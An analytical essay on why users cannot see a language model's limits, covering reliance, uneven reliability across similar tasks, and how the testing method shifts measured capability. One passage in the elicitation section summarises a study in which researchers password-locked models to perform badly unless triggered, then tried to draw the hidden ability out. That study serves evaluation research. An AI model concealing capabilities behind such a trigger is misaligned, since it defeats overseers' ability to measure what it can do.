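# Users' inability to see a model's limits and its consequences for safe reliance

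## What it means for a user to see a model's limits

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer written requests. Recent models can also read images, run code and operate other software. Most people use one by typing into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model gets some tasks right almost every time, others wrong almost every time, and many right only on some attempts. Its limits are the points at which it fails or becomes unreliable. Users usually cannot see these limits, and the answers do little to reveal them because a wrong answer tends to be as fluent as a right one.

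Since the 1980s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and software, have studied how people find out what a device can do. Most of the useful vocabulary for discussing whether users can see a model's limits comes from their work.

### A box without edges

Conventional software lists its functions. A pocket calculator has a key for addition and none for translation, so nobody tries to translate with it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the calculator, whose designers fixed its functions in advance, with ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite an appliance's installation instructions for a five-year-old has in effect created a function that no designer put on a menu. ChatGPT's text box accepts any request, vague or detailed, and the same request may produce a different reply next time.

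Some interfaces show the user a world of objects, where moving a picture of a file moves the file. Others work through conversation about a world the user never sees. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) draws this distinction and notes that showing the objects on the screen rules out a class of mistakes, because "you can't point at a nonexistent object". In a conversation, the user can ask for something the program cannot do. A command-line program of 1985 would at least have returned an error message, but a chatbot will often attempt the task anyway.

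In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2013) uses *discoverability* to mean whether a person can work out which actions are possible, and where and how to perform them. He describes a friend who got trapped between two rows of glass doors at the entrance of a post office. The architect had hidden the hinges and pillars for the sake of looks, so the friend pushed on the hinge side, felt no movement and wrongly concluded that the door was locked. Discoverability has to cover more for a language model than for a door, because a user needs to find out where the system fails as well as what it can do.

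The user comes away from such encounters with a *mental model*, a set of working beliefs about what a thing does, how it works and when it goes wrong. Norman observes that people build these models from whatever they can find, such as the look of the device, experience with similar devices, advertisements, articles and the manual, and that the models are often wrong. His own refrigerator had two controls, labelled for the freezer and for the fresh food, which suggested two independent cooling systems. In fact, one control set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. He had to wait 24 hours to see the effect of each adjustment, so experience did little to correct the false model. A chatbot offers even fewer clues, only an empty box, perhaps a few sample requests, and the tone of its answers.

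### Execution, evaluation and envisioning

The same book, Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), describes two "gulfs" between a person and a device. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of working out how to operate it. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of working out what happened and whether it met the goal. Norman illustrates both with his landlady's stuck filing cabinet. The drawer handle made it obvious what to do, so the gulf of execution was small at first, but it grew once pulling had failed and nothing about the cabinet suggested what to try next. The gulf of evaluation was also small at first, because Norman could see that the drawer had stayed shut, but when he twisted and wiggled it he could not tell whether he was getting any closer to opening it. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), Norman credits the idea of the two gulfs to Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

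Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because the user only needs to state a wish in ordinary language, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the output varies and is hard to judge. A wider gulf of evaluation would make a model's limits harder to see, since a wrong total at the bottom of a column looks exactly like a right one.

They also add the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between what a person first has in mind and a request that makes good use of what the model can do. Suppose someone types "Write a toast for Taylor". The reply will be generic, because the request leaves out that Taylor is a best friend, is retiring, plays golf and would enjoy a joke. The gulf has three parts. In the *capability gap*, the user does not know how to set a goal that the model can accomplish. In the *instruction gap*, the user has a goal but cannot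 put it into words that produce the intended result. In the *intentionality gap*, the user has no clear expectation of the output, and so no standard to judge it by. Someone who asks for a finished toast without planning it, even roughly, has trouble seeing what the draft is missing or whether the model could do better, and may accept the draft as it is.

In 1986, Norman had already counted forming an intention as the first step across the gulf of execution. Subramonyam and colleagues reply that designers could take this step for granted when interfaces consisted of buttons, because a person who clicks "Bold" wants bold type. That seems right, and it makes envisioning less a separate gulf than a part of the gulf of execution that menus used to bridge. A menu shows people what they might want. Without one, users have to form an intention before they know what is possible, and they won't request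 an ability that never occurs to them.

The evidence that people find this hard is reasonable but ageing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that users consistently struggle to write requests with enough detail, citing a 2023 study. Models have since become much better at guessing what a short request means, which helps with the instruction gap but does little for a person who never thinks to ask.

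### What a user can fail to see

A *capability* is something a model can do under some way of asking, equipping and running it. Formal definitions add that the behaviour has to be stable. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m is a score for the behaviour, q is a question from some family of questions, p is one of the ways of phrasing the request, E is the average over both, and τ is a baseline. The average has to stay well above the baseline, and small changes of wording must not destroy it. The paper also separates *latent* capabilities, which the right prompt or some steering of the model can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. To an ordinary user the two look the same. The request fails in either case.

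A single attempt reveals little about a model's limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the output on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding only because the question was confusingly worded, and a model may likewise fail because of the format of the request. A success can also mislead, since it may be luck.

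A *failure mode* is an error that recurs under conditions one can describe, such as dropping the last line of a table whenever the table runs onto a second page. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about finding weaknesses to fix through training, treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may have been ambiguous wording or an accident of that particular run. It proposes grouping test items that share conditions and looking for a pattern across the group. Developers can do this with thousands of items, but a user with one invoice has nothing to compare it with.

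Take that person, who has a scanned invoice with thirty lines and wants to know the total.

- The user may not know that the chatbot accepts images at all. This is a question about whether a *feature* exists, and a button or a line of help text settles it.
- The user may know about the upload button and still not know whether the model can read a column of figures from a scan and add it up. This is a question about whether the model *can do the task*, and no button answers it. A successful trial is some evidence.
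- The user may have seen the model do it and not know *how often it fails*. Only repeated trials with known answers can show that.

People often confuse the last two questions, but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to separate them. With a fixed computing budget, a model has some probability of solving each task. If that probability is below a tiny threshold, the task is practically impossible, and if it is above a much higher one, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two thresholds, the outcome varies from one attempt to the next, and this is where a user's own testing misleads most. Suppose a model gets the total wrong on one invoice in twenty, at random. A user who checks the first five totals by hand has a 77% chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of finding them all correct, but the sixth is still as likely to be wrong as the first was.

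### Accepting and rejecting

After the chatbot gives a total, the user either trusts it and pays, or ignores it and adds up the lines by hand. The total can be right or wrong either way, so there are four cases.

| | User accepts the total | User sets the total aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Total is right** | Appropriate reliance: the right amount goes out and the user saves some time | Underreliance: the user does needless work, and may introduce an error |
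| **Total is wrong** | Overreliance: the wrong amount goes out | Appropriate reliance: the error does no harm |

*Overreliance* is acting on a model's output when it is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting the output, or not seeking it, when it would have been right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. All three describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two don't always match. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody in a hurry may rely on a system without trusting it much. The paper also counts handing over a task that one should have kept as overreliance, which includes cases with no single wrong answer to accept. The invoice is an easy example because its total is either right or wrong, but much of what chatbots write is partly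 right or a matter of judgement.

Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and possibly just as harmful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), covers 22 studies, of which 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Laboratory studies will also tend to miss underreliance by people who never think to ask the model. Experimenters normally show the model's advice to every participant and count how often it is rejected, which leaves out someone who never thought of uploading an invoice.

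The table has a weakness, which Raees and Papangelis discuss. It records whether the user ended up in the right cell, but not how they got there. A bookkeeper who has already added up the lines, and then sees the chatbot arrive at the same figure, is counted under "appropriate reliance" without having relied on anything. The review describes a stricter measure from Schemmer and colleagues, who look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. They check whether people who were wrong switched to right advice, and whether people who were right rejected wrong advice. This is a better test of whether someone can tell good output from bad, but it requires the person to answer first. Although 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer, few people use a chatbot that way, because they ask it to total an invoice to avoid doing it themselves.

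If a model gets 98 totals in 100 right, a user who accepts every total makes the right choice 98 times without any discernment. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that measures based on outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. For small invoices, accepting every total could be sensible if the user knows that the figure is 98 and has decided that two errors are better than a hundred checks. A user who does not know the failure rate cannot make that decision, even if they happen to accept every total too.

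### The argument

The case that hidden limits lead to bad reliance comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A model's reliability differs between tasks that look alike to the user (researchers call this jaggedness).
2. The interface does not show where reliability is high and where it is low.
3. Users therefore infer it, from few observations.
4. Users act on what they have inferred.

Hence users rely on the model in some places where it fails, and leave it alone in some places where it would have worked.

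Each premise is an empirical claim that researchers can test. They can run a model on matched pairs of tasks and ask people to predict from the interface which ones it will get right. They can then show people a few answers, record how their expectations change, and compare those expectations with what the same people later accept. One premise can also fail while the others hold. If an accounting tool accurately highlights every figure it had difficulty reading, the second premise is false for that tool. The fourth is weak wherever checking takes little effort. A programmer who runs every piece of generated code against good tests can have quite mistaken beliefs about the model and suffer little harm from them.

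One half of the conclusion can also grow while the other shrinks. If a new model becomes reliable at a task that its predecessor got wrong, people who relied on the old model too much are better off without having learned anything. People who stopped using the model for that task after a bad result now lose more than before, and they will not find out unless they try again.

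## How reliability varies between similar tasks, and what it costs not to know where

Jaggedness is a model's uneven reliability across tasks that look alike to the user. Researchers picture a frontier that separates the tasks a model handles well from those it doesn't. Because this frontier is jagged, a model can do poorly on a task that seems easy and well on one that looks harder.

### The consultants

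The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues released as a working paper in September 2023. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the public had then had generative AI for less than a year, and there was almost no rigorous field evidence of its effect on professional work. The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest model), and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

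One part of the experiment used 18 small, ordinary consulting tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and drafting a press release for it. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. The other part used a business case that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Details in the interview notes changed the answer that the spreadsheet seemed to give. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case, and the success rate among those with GPT-4 was 19 percentage points lower on average.

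The experiment established that the same tool could help with some consulting work and hurt with other work that looked similar. It is weak evidence of how much the model's reliability varied between similar tasks, because the finding of harm rests on a single case chosen to make the model fail. The experiment measured people working with a model, so it can't separate GPT-4's errors from the consultants' willingness to accept them. The paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, but its results describe a model from 2023. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on his blog One Useful Thing in 2023 that no one knew the full range of what the most advanced models could do.

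### Four versions of an easy question

Models have improved greatly since then, so jaggedness may have been a passing weakness of early ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best current evidence. It tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign with letters in different colours. Other questions involve sorting a list, following an arrow or reading text in a picture, which a chatbot must also do when a user gives it a scanned invoice.

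The questions come in 136 families of four. For each family, the researchers wrote one question, the *seed*, then made three variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture, while keeping the skill and difficulty the same. The variants of the neon sign question ask for the colours of the second letter of each word in a sentence, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Anyone who can answer one of these four questions can presumably answer them all.

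To check that the questions were easy, the researchers had four people answer each seed once, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, then dropped more families after an audit for ambiguity and wrong reference answers. On the remaining 136 seeds, people gave 494 right answers out of 544 (90.8%), typically in about a minute. That figure is high partly because the filter removed every seed that scored below 75%. Over all 315 candidate seeds, it was 80.3%.

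The questions are easy, but the human baseline doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Nobody in it answered the variants or answered the same question several times. The researchers required the models to get sixteen answers in a row right, and a person who slipped at random on 9% of questions would do that only about one time in five.

### Ceiling and floor

Each model answered each question six times. Published scores usually report how often a single attempt succeeds. Kelly and colleagues add two measures for repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are right. If a model gave c right answers in n runs, then

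pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

A model that gets a question right in 5 of 6 runs can score 83%, 100% or 33%, depending on the metric. Pass@1, its score for a single attempt, is 5/6, or 83%. The other two metrics use the 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Pass@4 is the share of picks with at least one right answer, which is 100% because only one run was wrong. Pass^4 is the share of picks with four right answers, which is 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 picks leave out the wrong run.

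Pass@k measures a model's *capability ceiling*, what it gets right at least once in several attempts, and pass^k measures its *reliability floor*, what it gets right every time. For a family of four questions, the floor is the product of the four pass^4 scores, the chance that all sixteen answers (four to each question) are right. If a model answers three of the questions perfectly and gets the fourth right in 5 of 6 runs, its floor is 33%. If it gets each of the four right in 5 of 6 runs, the floor is about 1%.

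These are the results for six of the models, each at its highest tested setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | Right on one attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
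| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one attempt, but on average they get all sixteen answers right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models on one attempt also become large when all sixteen answers have to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra by the first measure and 29.4 points behind by the second.

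Kelly and colleagues conclude from the third column that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability. That seems a little generous, because a model that always answers three siblings correctly and always misses the fourth scores 100% in that column. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% on one attempt and 97.9% when it needs only one success in four attempts at the same question, so nearly all of its errors are on questions that it misses every time.

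### Where the errors fall

If errors were randomly distributed, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top five models do so 85.8% of the time on average, so their errors must be clustered, and users could in principle learn to avoid them.

How much a user could learn depends on where a model's errors cluster, and most of the clustering is on single questions. If its errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same question right four times in a row in about 91.5% of cases, but it does so in 97.5%. Someone who sends the same request every week will therefore soon find out whether it works. This is less true of weaker models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall at the floor comes from questions a model misses in all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes gets right.

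A model's success on one question is a much weaker guide to its success on sibling questions. If success on each question in a family were independent of success on the other three, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a floor of 77.4%. Its actual floor is 80.5%, and the difference is similarly small for the other leading models, between 1.9 and 7.8 points. When one of the top twelve models fails anywhere in a family, it usually fails on just one question (in 61% to 85% of such families) and answers the other three correctly in every run. I think this is the study's strongest evidence for the premise, because users usually want to know whether a model can do a task similar to last week's, rather than the exact same one.

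Broad categories are more predictable. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging a position, direction or path. Among the top nine models, floors run from 83% to 97% on text-only families and from 64% to 89% on families with pictures. Checking every answer that involves an image would therefore be a useful rule for users of these models. They would still check many right answers, though, and they could easily overlook near misses, such as a count that is off by one, which made up 40% of the failures the researchers examined.

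A person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to how well models do in these categories. People were most accurate on the picture questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%), while the models were best at mathematics (98%) and worst at pictures (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. The human figures cover all the candidate seeds and the model figures cover only the final ones, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages.

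Different companies' models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It produced wrong answers in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11 wrong answers. A user who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer therefore probably gets less protection than the different brands suggest.

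### The filter

An obvious objection is that the researchers selected for failures, so finding them is unsurprising. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four runs, and they kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. When they later cut each family from five questions to four, they generally dropped either a question their audit had flagged or an easy one.

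The objection is right about the level of the scores. A floor of 80% on these families does not show how often a model fails on everyday requests, and Kelly and colleagues state that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday use. The objection is weaker against the comparison between siblings. All siblings passed through much the same filter, so the filter can't easily explain why a model always answers three correctly but has trouble with the fourth. Sixteen of the 18 models also came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to defeat those particular models, although the filtering used earlier models from the same three companies.

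The filter also complicates measuring progress. GPT-5.5, which has a floor of 51.7%, was one of the models used to select the questions, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% would exaggerate the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol was not used in the selection and has a floor of 54.2%, so most of the gain looks real, and it is large. The premise holds for the best models of late 2026, but it is weakening quickly on elementary questions. The test also allowed no tools, and how much tools or more reasoning time would change the measured floor is a separate question.

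### A price for not knowing

Unevenness alone would do little harm if users could see it. They would hand over the tasks that work and keep the others. Joshua Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), uses a small mathematical model to work out what users lose when they can't see it. (Gans is an economist, and "model" in that title means a set of equations.)

All possible tasks can be pictured as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that varies randomly along the line, following Brownian motion. This means that the difference between the correct answers to two tasks a distance d apart has a mean of zero and a variance of d. Answers are therefore similar for neighbouring tasks but can differ greatly for distant ones.

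The AI has the correct answers at certain points only. These points are scattered at random with an average density of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process), which leaves many short gaps and a few long ones. The average gap is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the best available guess is to draw a straight line between the known answers at the two ends. If the gap has length X and the task lies a fraction t of the way across, the expected squared error of the guess is

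σ² = X · t(1 − t).

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, peaks at X/4 in the middle and averages X/6. Both the peak and the average grow in proportion to the gap's length.

A user who relies on the AI for a task gets a payoff of

U = 1 − σ²/q,

and a user who leaves it alone gets zero. The number q is the error at which the user would be just as well off without the AI. It is large when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and small when they are costly.

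Gans explains the next step with a bridge whose pylons are the known points and whose planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 2 of every 10 metres on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A random point is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps take up more room.

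With randomly scattered points the effect is larger. A gap of length x catches a random task with a probability proportional to x, and the average gap that a task falls into works out at 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. Dividing by 6 gives the average error a user meets, 1/(3λ). The average payoff from relying on the AI for everything is then 1 − 1/(3λq). This is zero or more exactly when

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

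That is the adoption rule for a user who knows the averages but can't tell one task from another. A user who averaged over gaps, as the engineer did, would get 1/(6λ) and start relying on the AI too soon. Gans argues that public test scores encourage this mistake because many of them weight every subject or type of task equally, regardless of how much of people's work it covers. If a firm buys an AI based on such a score, the errors its staff experience could be up to twice what the firm can tolerate.

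Putting the bridge into the payoff formula, with q = 1, shows what different amounts of knowledge are worth.

| What the user knows | What the user does | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| The average span is 5 metres | Expects 1 − 5/6 = +0.17 and always relies on the AI | −0.13 |
| The average span underfoot is 6.8 metres | Never relies on it | 0 |
| Which spans are short | Relies on it on the short spans only | +0.13 |
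| The expected error at every spot | Also relies on it near the ends of the long spans | +0.24 |

All four rows use the same AI. The payoff of −0.13 is 1 − 6.8/6. On a short span the average error is 2/6, so the payoff is 0.67. One task in five falls on a short span, which gives 0.67/5, or +0.13. In the last row, the user also relies on the AI for the first and last 1.17 metres of each long span, where a pylon is near enough to keep the expected error below 1.

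### Which assumptions matter

The paper contains no data, so its results are only as good as its assumptions. Some of these are not essential. The inspection paradox requires only unequal gaps, not Brownian motion or randomly scattered points. If CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean, the average experienced gap is (1 + CV²) times the ordinary average. That factor is 1.36 for the bridge, 2 for randomly scattered points and 1 for perfectly even spacing. Gans also shows that a similar effect appears when tasks differ in many ways at once and don't fit on a line.

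The argument depends mostly on the assumption that tasks arrive evenly along the line, regardless of where the AI is good. But people probably ask most often about things that others have written a lot about, which are also the things a language model has seen most in training. Suppose a walker spends a share p of the time on the long spans. The average span underfoot is then 2 + 6p metres, and always relying on the AI is worthwhile as long as p is below two thirds. With p at 20%, the average span underfoot is 3.2 metres, which is less than the engineer's average of 5, and the payoff is +0.47. Whether an ordinary average overstates or understates a model's reliability therefore depends on what its users ask, which neither Gans nor Kelly and colleagues measured. The paper's remedy is sensible either way, because an organisation should weight test scores by how often each kind of task turns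 up in its own work.

In the equations, the expected error changes gradually from one task to the next, so how the AI does on one task is good evidence of how it will do on similar ones. But on the easy questions in the DeepMind results, a failure on one sibling was weak evidence about the others. Either reliability changes abruptly between very similar tasks, or the questions that people see as similar are not similar for the model. In both cases, a user would find the reliable regions harder to map than the equations suggest.

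### Better models and better warnings

Gans treats a bigger or better-trained AI as one with more known points, and so a higher λ. Doubling the density of known points on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The span the walker is standing on now averages 3.4 metres instead of 6.8, and always relying on the AI yields +0.43. But the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, and the factor of 1.36 hasn't changed. On this account, average errors can fall steadily with scale while the relative unevenness stays the same, which would help to explain why excellent models still surprise people.

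This result nearly follows from the assumption that the new points fall in the same pattern as the old ones. A developer could instead aim new points at the worst gaps. With one extra pylon per pair of spans, the developer could halve either the 8-metre span or the 2-metre one. The engineer's average span would be 3.3 metres either way, but the walker's would differ greatly. Halving the long span lowers the average underfoot to 3.6 metres, with a payoff of +0.40 for always relying on the AI. Halving the short one leaves it at 6.6 metres, with a payoff of −0.10.

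The DeepMind scores loosely fit the idea that unevenness persists as models scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite falls short of a perfect sixteen in 96% of the picture families and 54% of the mathematical ones, a ratio of less than two. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figures are 9.8% and 1.7%, a ratio of almost six. The stronger model is far better at both but more uneven in relative terms. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a failure rate can't exceed 100% and so the weaker model's ratio couldn't reach two when it already falls short in 54% of the mathematical families.

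Users can also gain from the same AI if they are warned about the task in front of them. Gans calls this calibration. Ideally, users see the expected error for each task before deciding whether to rely on the AI. They then never do worse than users without this information, and they always get some benefit from the AI, even when it is too unreliable to use for everything. At the threshold q = 1/(3λ), always relying on the AI has an average value of zero. With perfect warnings, the formula gives a value of about 0.34 per task, on a scale where an answer known to be exact has a value of 1.

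Warnings are also most valuable at that threshold, compared with the better of the two uninformed choices, always using the AI and never using it. Far below the threshold, the AI produces little good output to pick out, and far above it, little bad output to avoid. Having a person check each answer is likewise most valuable at the threshold, where it is worthwhile if it reveals the expected error and costs less than 0.34 per task. Checking becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, even though each remaining error does as much damage as before.

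Warnings also change how much users gain from a better AI. Below the threshold, a modest improvement does not help an uninformed user, who should still avoid the AI, but it immediately helps a user with good warnings. Above the threshold, the informed user gains less from an improvement than the uninformed user does, having already avoided many of the errors it removes.

### Learning where a model works

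Real users don't see the expected error for each task. They have to work it out by using the AI and checking what comes back. Gans considers a very diligent learner, who assumes that similar tasks have similar error rates and always tests next wherever the remaining uncertainty is greatest. If m is the greatest remaining uncertainty after t tests, then after an initial period of t₀ tests

m ≤ 4s²γ / (t − t₀),

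where s² is the noise in a single test and γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole landscape.

The important quantity is γ, which grows faster when tasks can differ in more independent ways. Under one standard assumption about how sharply reliability varies between similar tasks, and ignoring slow-growing factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to t^(−3/(3 + d)), where t is the number of tests and d is the number of ways in which tasks can differ. With d = 1, such as invoices from a single supplier that differ only in length, halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many tests. With d = 30, it takes about 2,000 times as many. This fits the common experience that people learn quickly where a chatbot works in a narrow routine and slowly, if at all, in open-ended work.

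The inequality puts a ceiling on the learner's uncertainty, so it guarantees that this learner does *at least* this well, rather than setting a speed limit on mastery, as the paper says. In open-ended work the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful, which gives reason to suspect that learning is slow there but doesn't prove it. However, hardly anyone is as diligent as this learner. Testing where one is least sure means handing over tasks that may well go wrong, and people with a lot at stake avoid that.

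Such caution can sustain itself. If a user relies on the AI only where past checks make it look safe, and never tests it elsewhere, they will see no evidence when a new version improves on tasks far from any they have tried, and will carry on as before. Gans shows that such an improvement has no value to the user until the first task outside the familiar region, and never has any if no such task comes. The proof assumes that experience carries over only to tasks within a fixed distance, and that a new version is never worse than the old one on any task. If updates sometimes break things that used to work, caution makes more sense, and the user also needs to recheck the familiar region.

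On the bridge, a user who has learned to rely on the AI only on the short spans earns 0.13 per task. The developer then puts a pylon in the middle of every long span, so the expected error is now at most 1 everywhere on the bridge. Relying on the AI everywhere would now earn 0.40 per task, but the user still avoids the old long spans and so earns only 0.13.

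## How the method of testing moves the measured limit

How often a language model fails at a task depends on how someone words the request, which tools the model has, how long it may work and how many tries it gets. Two careful testers can therefore measure quite different limits for the same model. On Gans's bridge, by contrast, each spot has one expected error, whoever is crossing.

*Elicitation* means everything a tester does to draw a capability out of a model, from rewording the request to training the model further. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's success rate under one method and its success rate under a better one. People who say that a model "cannot do X" have usually seen a low success rate under a single method. A model that miscounted the mugs in Google DeepMind's test, for example, might have counted them correctly with a tool for enlarging the picture.

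### The wording of the request

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A tester can describe the task more fully, add a few solved examples, or write the first words of the reply and let the model continue. How well these changes reveal hidden capability is hard to know, because nobody knows how much of it an ordinary model has.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid capabilities in language models themselves, so they knew what the models could really do. They trained the models to do badly on a task unless the request contained a password, then tried to restore the performance without it. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting was enough. On a programming task, prompting failed with the models in which they had hidden the ability most thoroughly. Someone who had only reworded the request would have concluded that those models could not program.

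An ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may be harder to elicit than one that only needs a better prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a tester can try many prompts, fail with all of them, and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### Tools and scaffolds

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides its work into steps and feeds results back to it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds after registering the predictions. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

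In the simplest scaffold, known as ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer. A second gives the same model three roles: a planner lists the steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and access to tools. These results are for Level 2 and exclude runs that a software defect cut short.

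| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

A different model scores highest under each scaffold. The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, and extra effort doesn't explain it. The five models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at this level with ReAct, 9 with a rater, and 6 with an executor.

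The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that a software error cut short. Anthropic's service had begun returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended 314 runs of Claude models early, all of them in the two scaffolds with a planner. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Excluding them is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. They may well have been on harder questions, because the error arose where the software had trimmed earlier web addresses out of a long history. The true gap is probably somewhere between 14 and 28 points.

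The tools also differed. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores with those two differ by barely a point, so the tools could explain much of the gap between ReAct and the others. Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence that the arrangement of the steps matters. With identical tools, it scored 26 points higher with a rater than with an executor, or 20 points higher if the broken runs count as failures. Gemini scored 11 points higher with the executor. A developer who reused Haiku's best scaffold for Gemini would have lost some of Gemini's performance.

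Starace had planned to run the models with their reasoning mode on, but switched it off to control costs. A separate planning step may partly replace the reasoning a model would otherwise do by itself. If so, the gaps would shrink with reasoning on, but the experiment didn't test this.

One registered prediction was that abler models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Claude models fit it well on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder Level 2 questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had smaller Level 2 gaps than Haiku and Sonnet (6 and 17 points), so the evidence against the prediction depends heavily on Opus, which also lost the most runs to the defect. These results make it unsafe to assume that strong models don't need a good scaffold, but they don't show that strong models need one more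 than weaker ones do.

### Forgetting between moves

ARC-AGI-3 has produced even larger gaps. Its small puzzle games have no stated rules or goal, and a model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026 in its *Results* table. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to reach that score. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

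The special setup is a "provider adapter", which lets the model use its developer's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) has fuller results for the previous version.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
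| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

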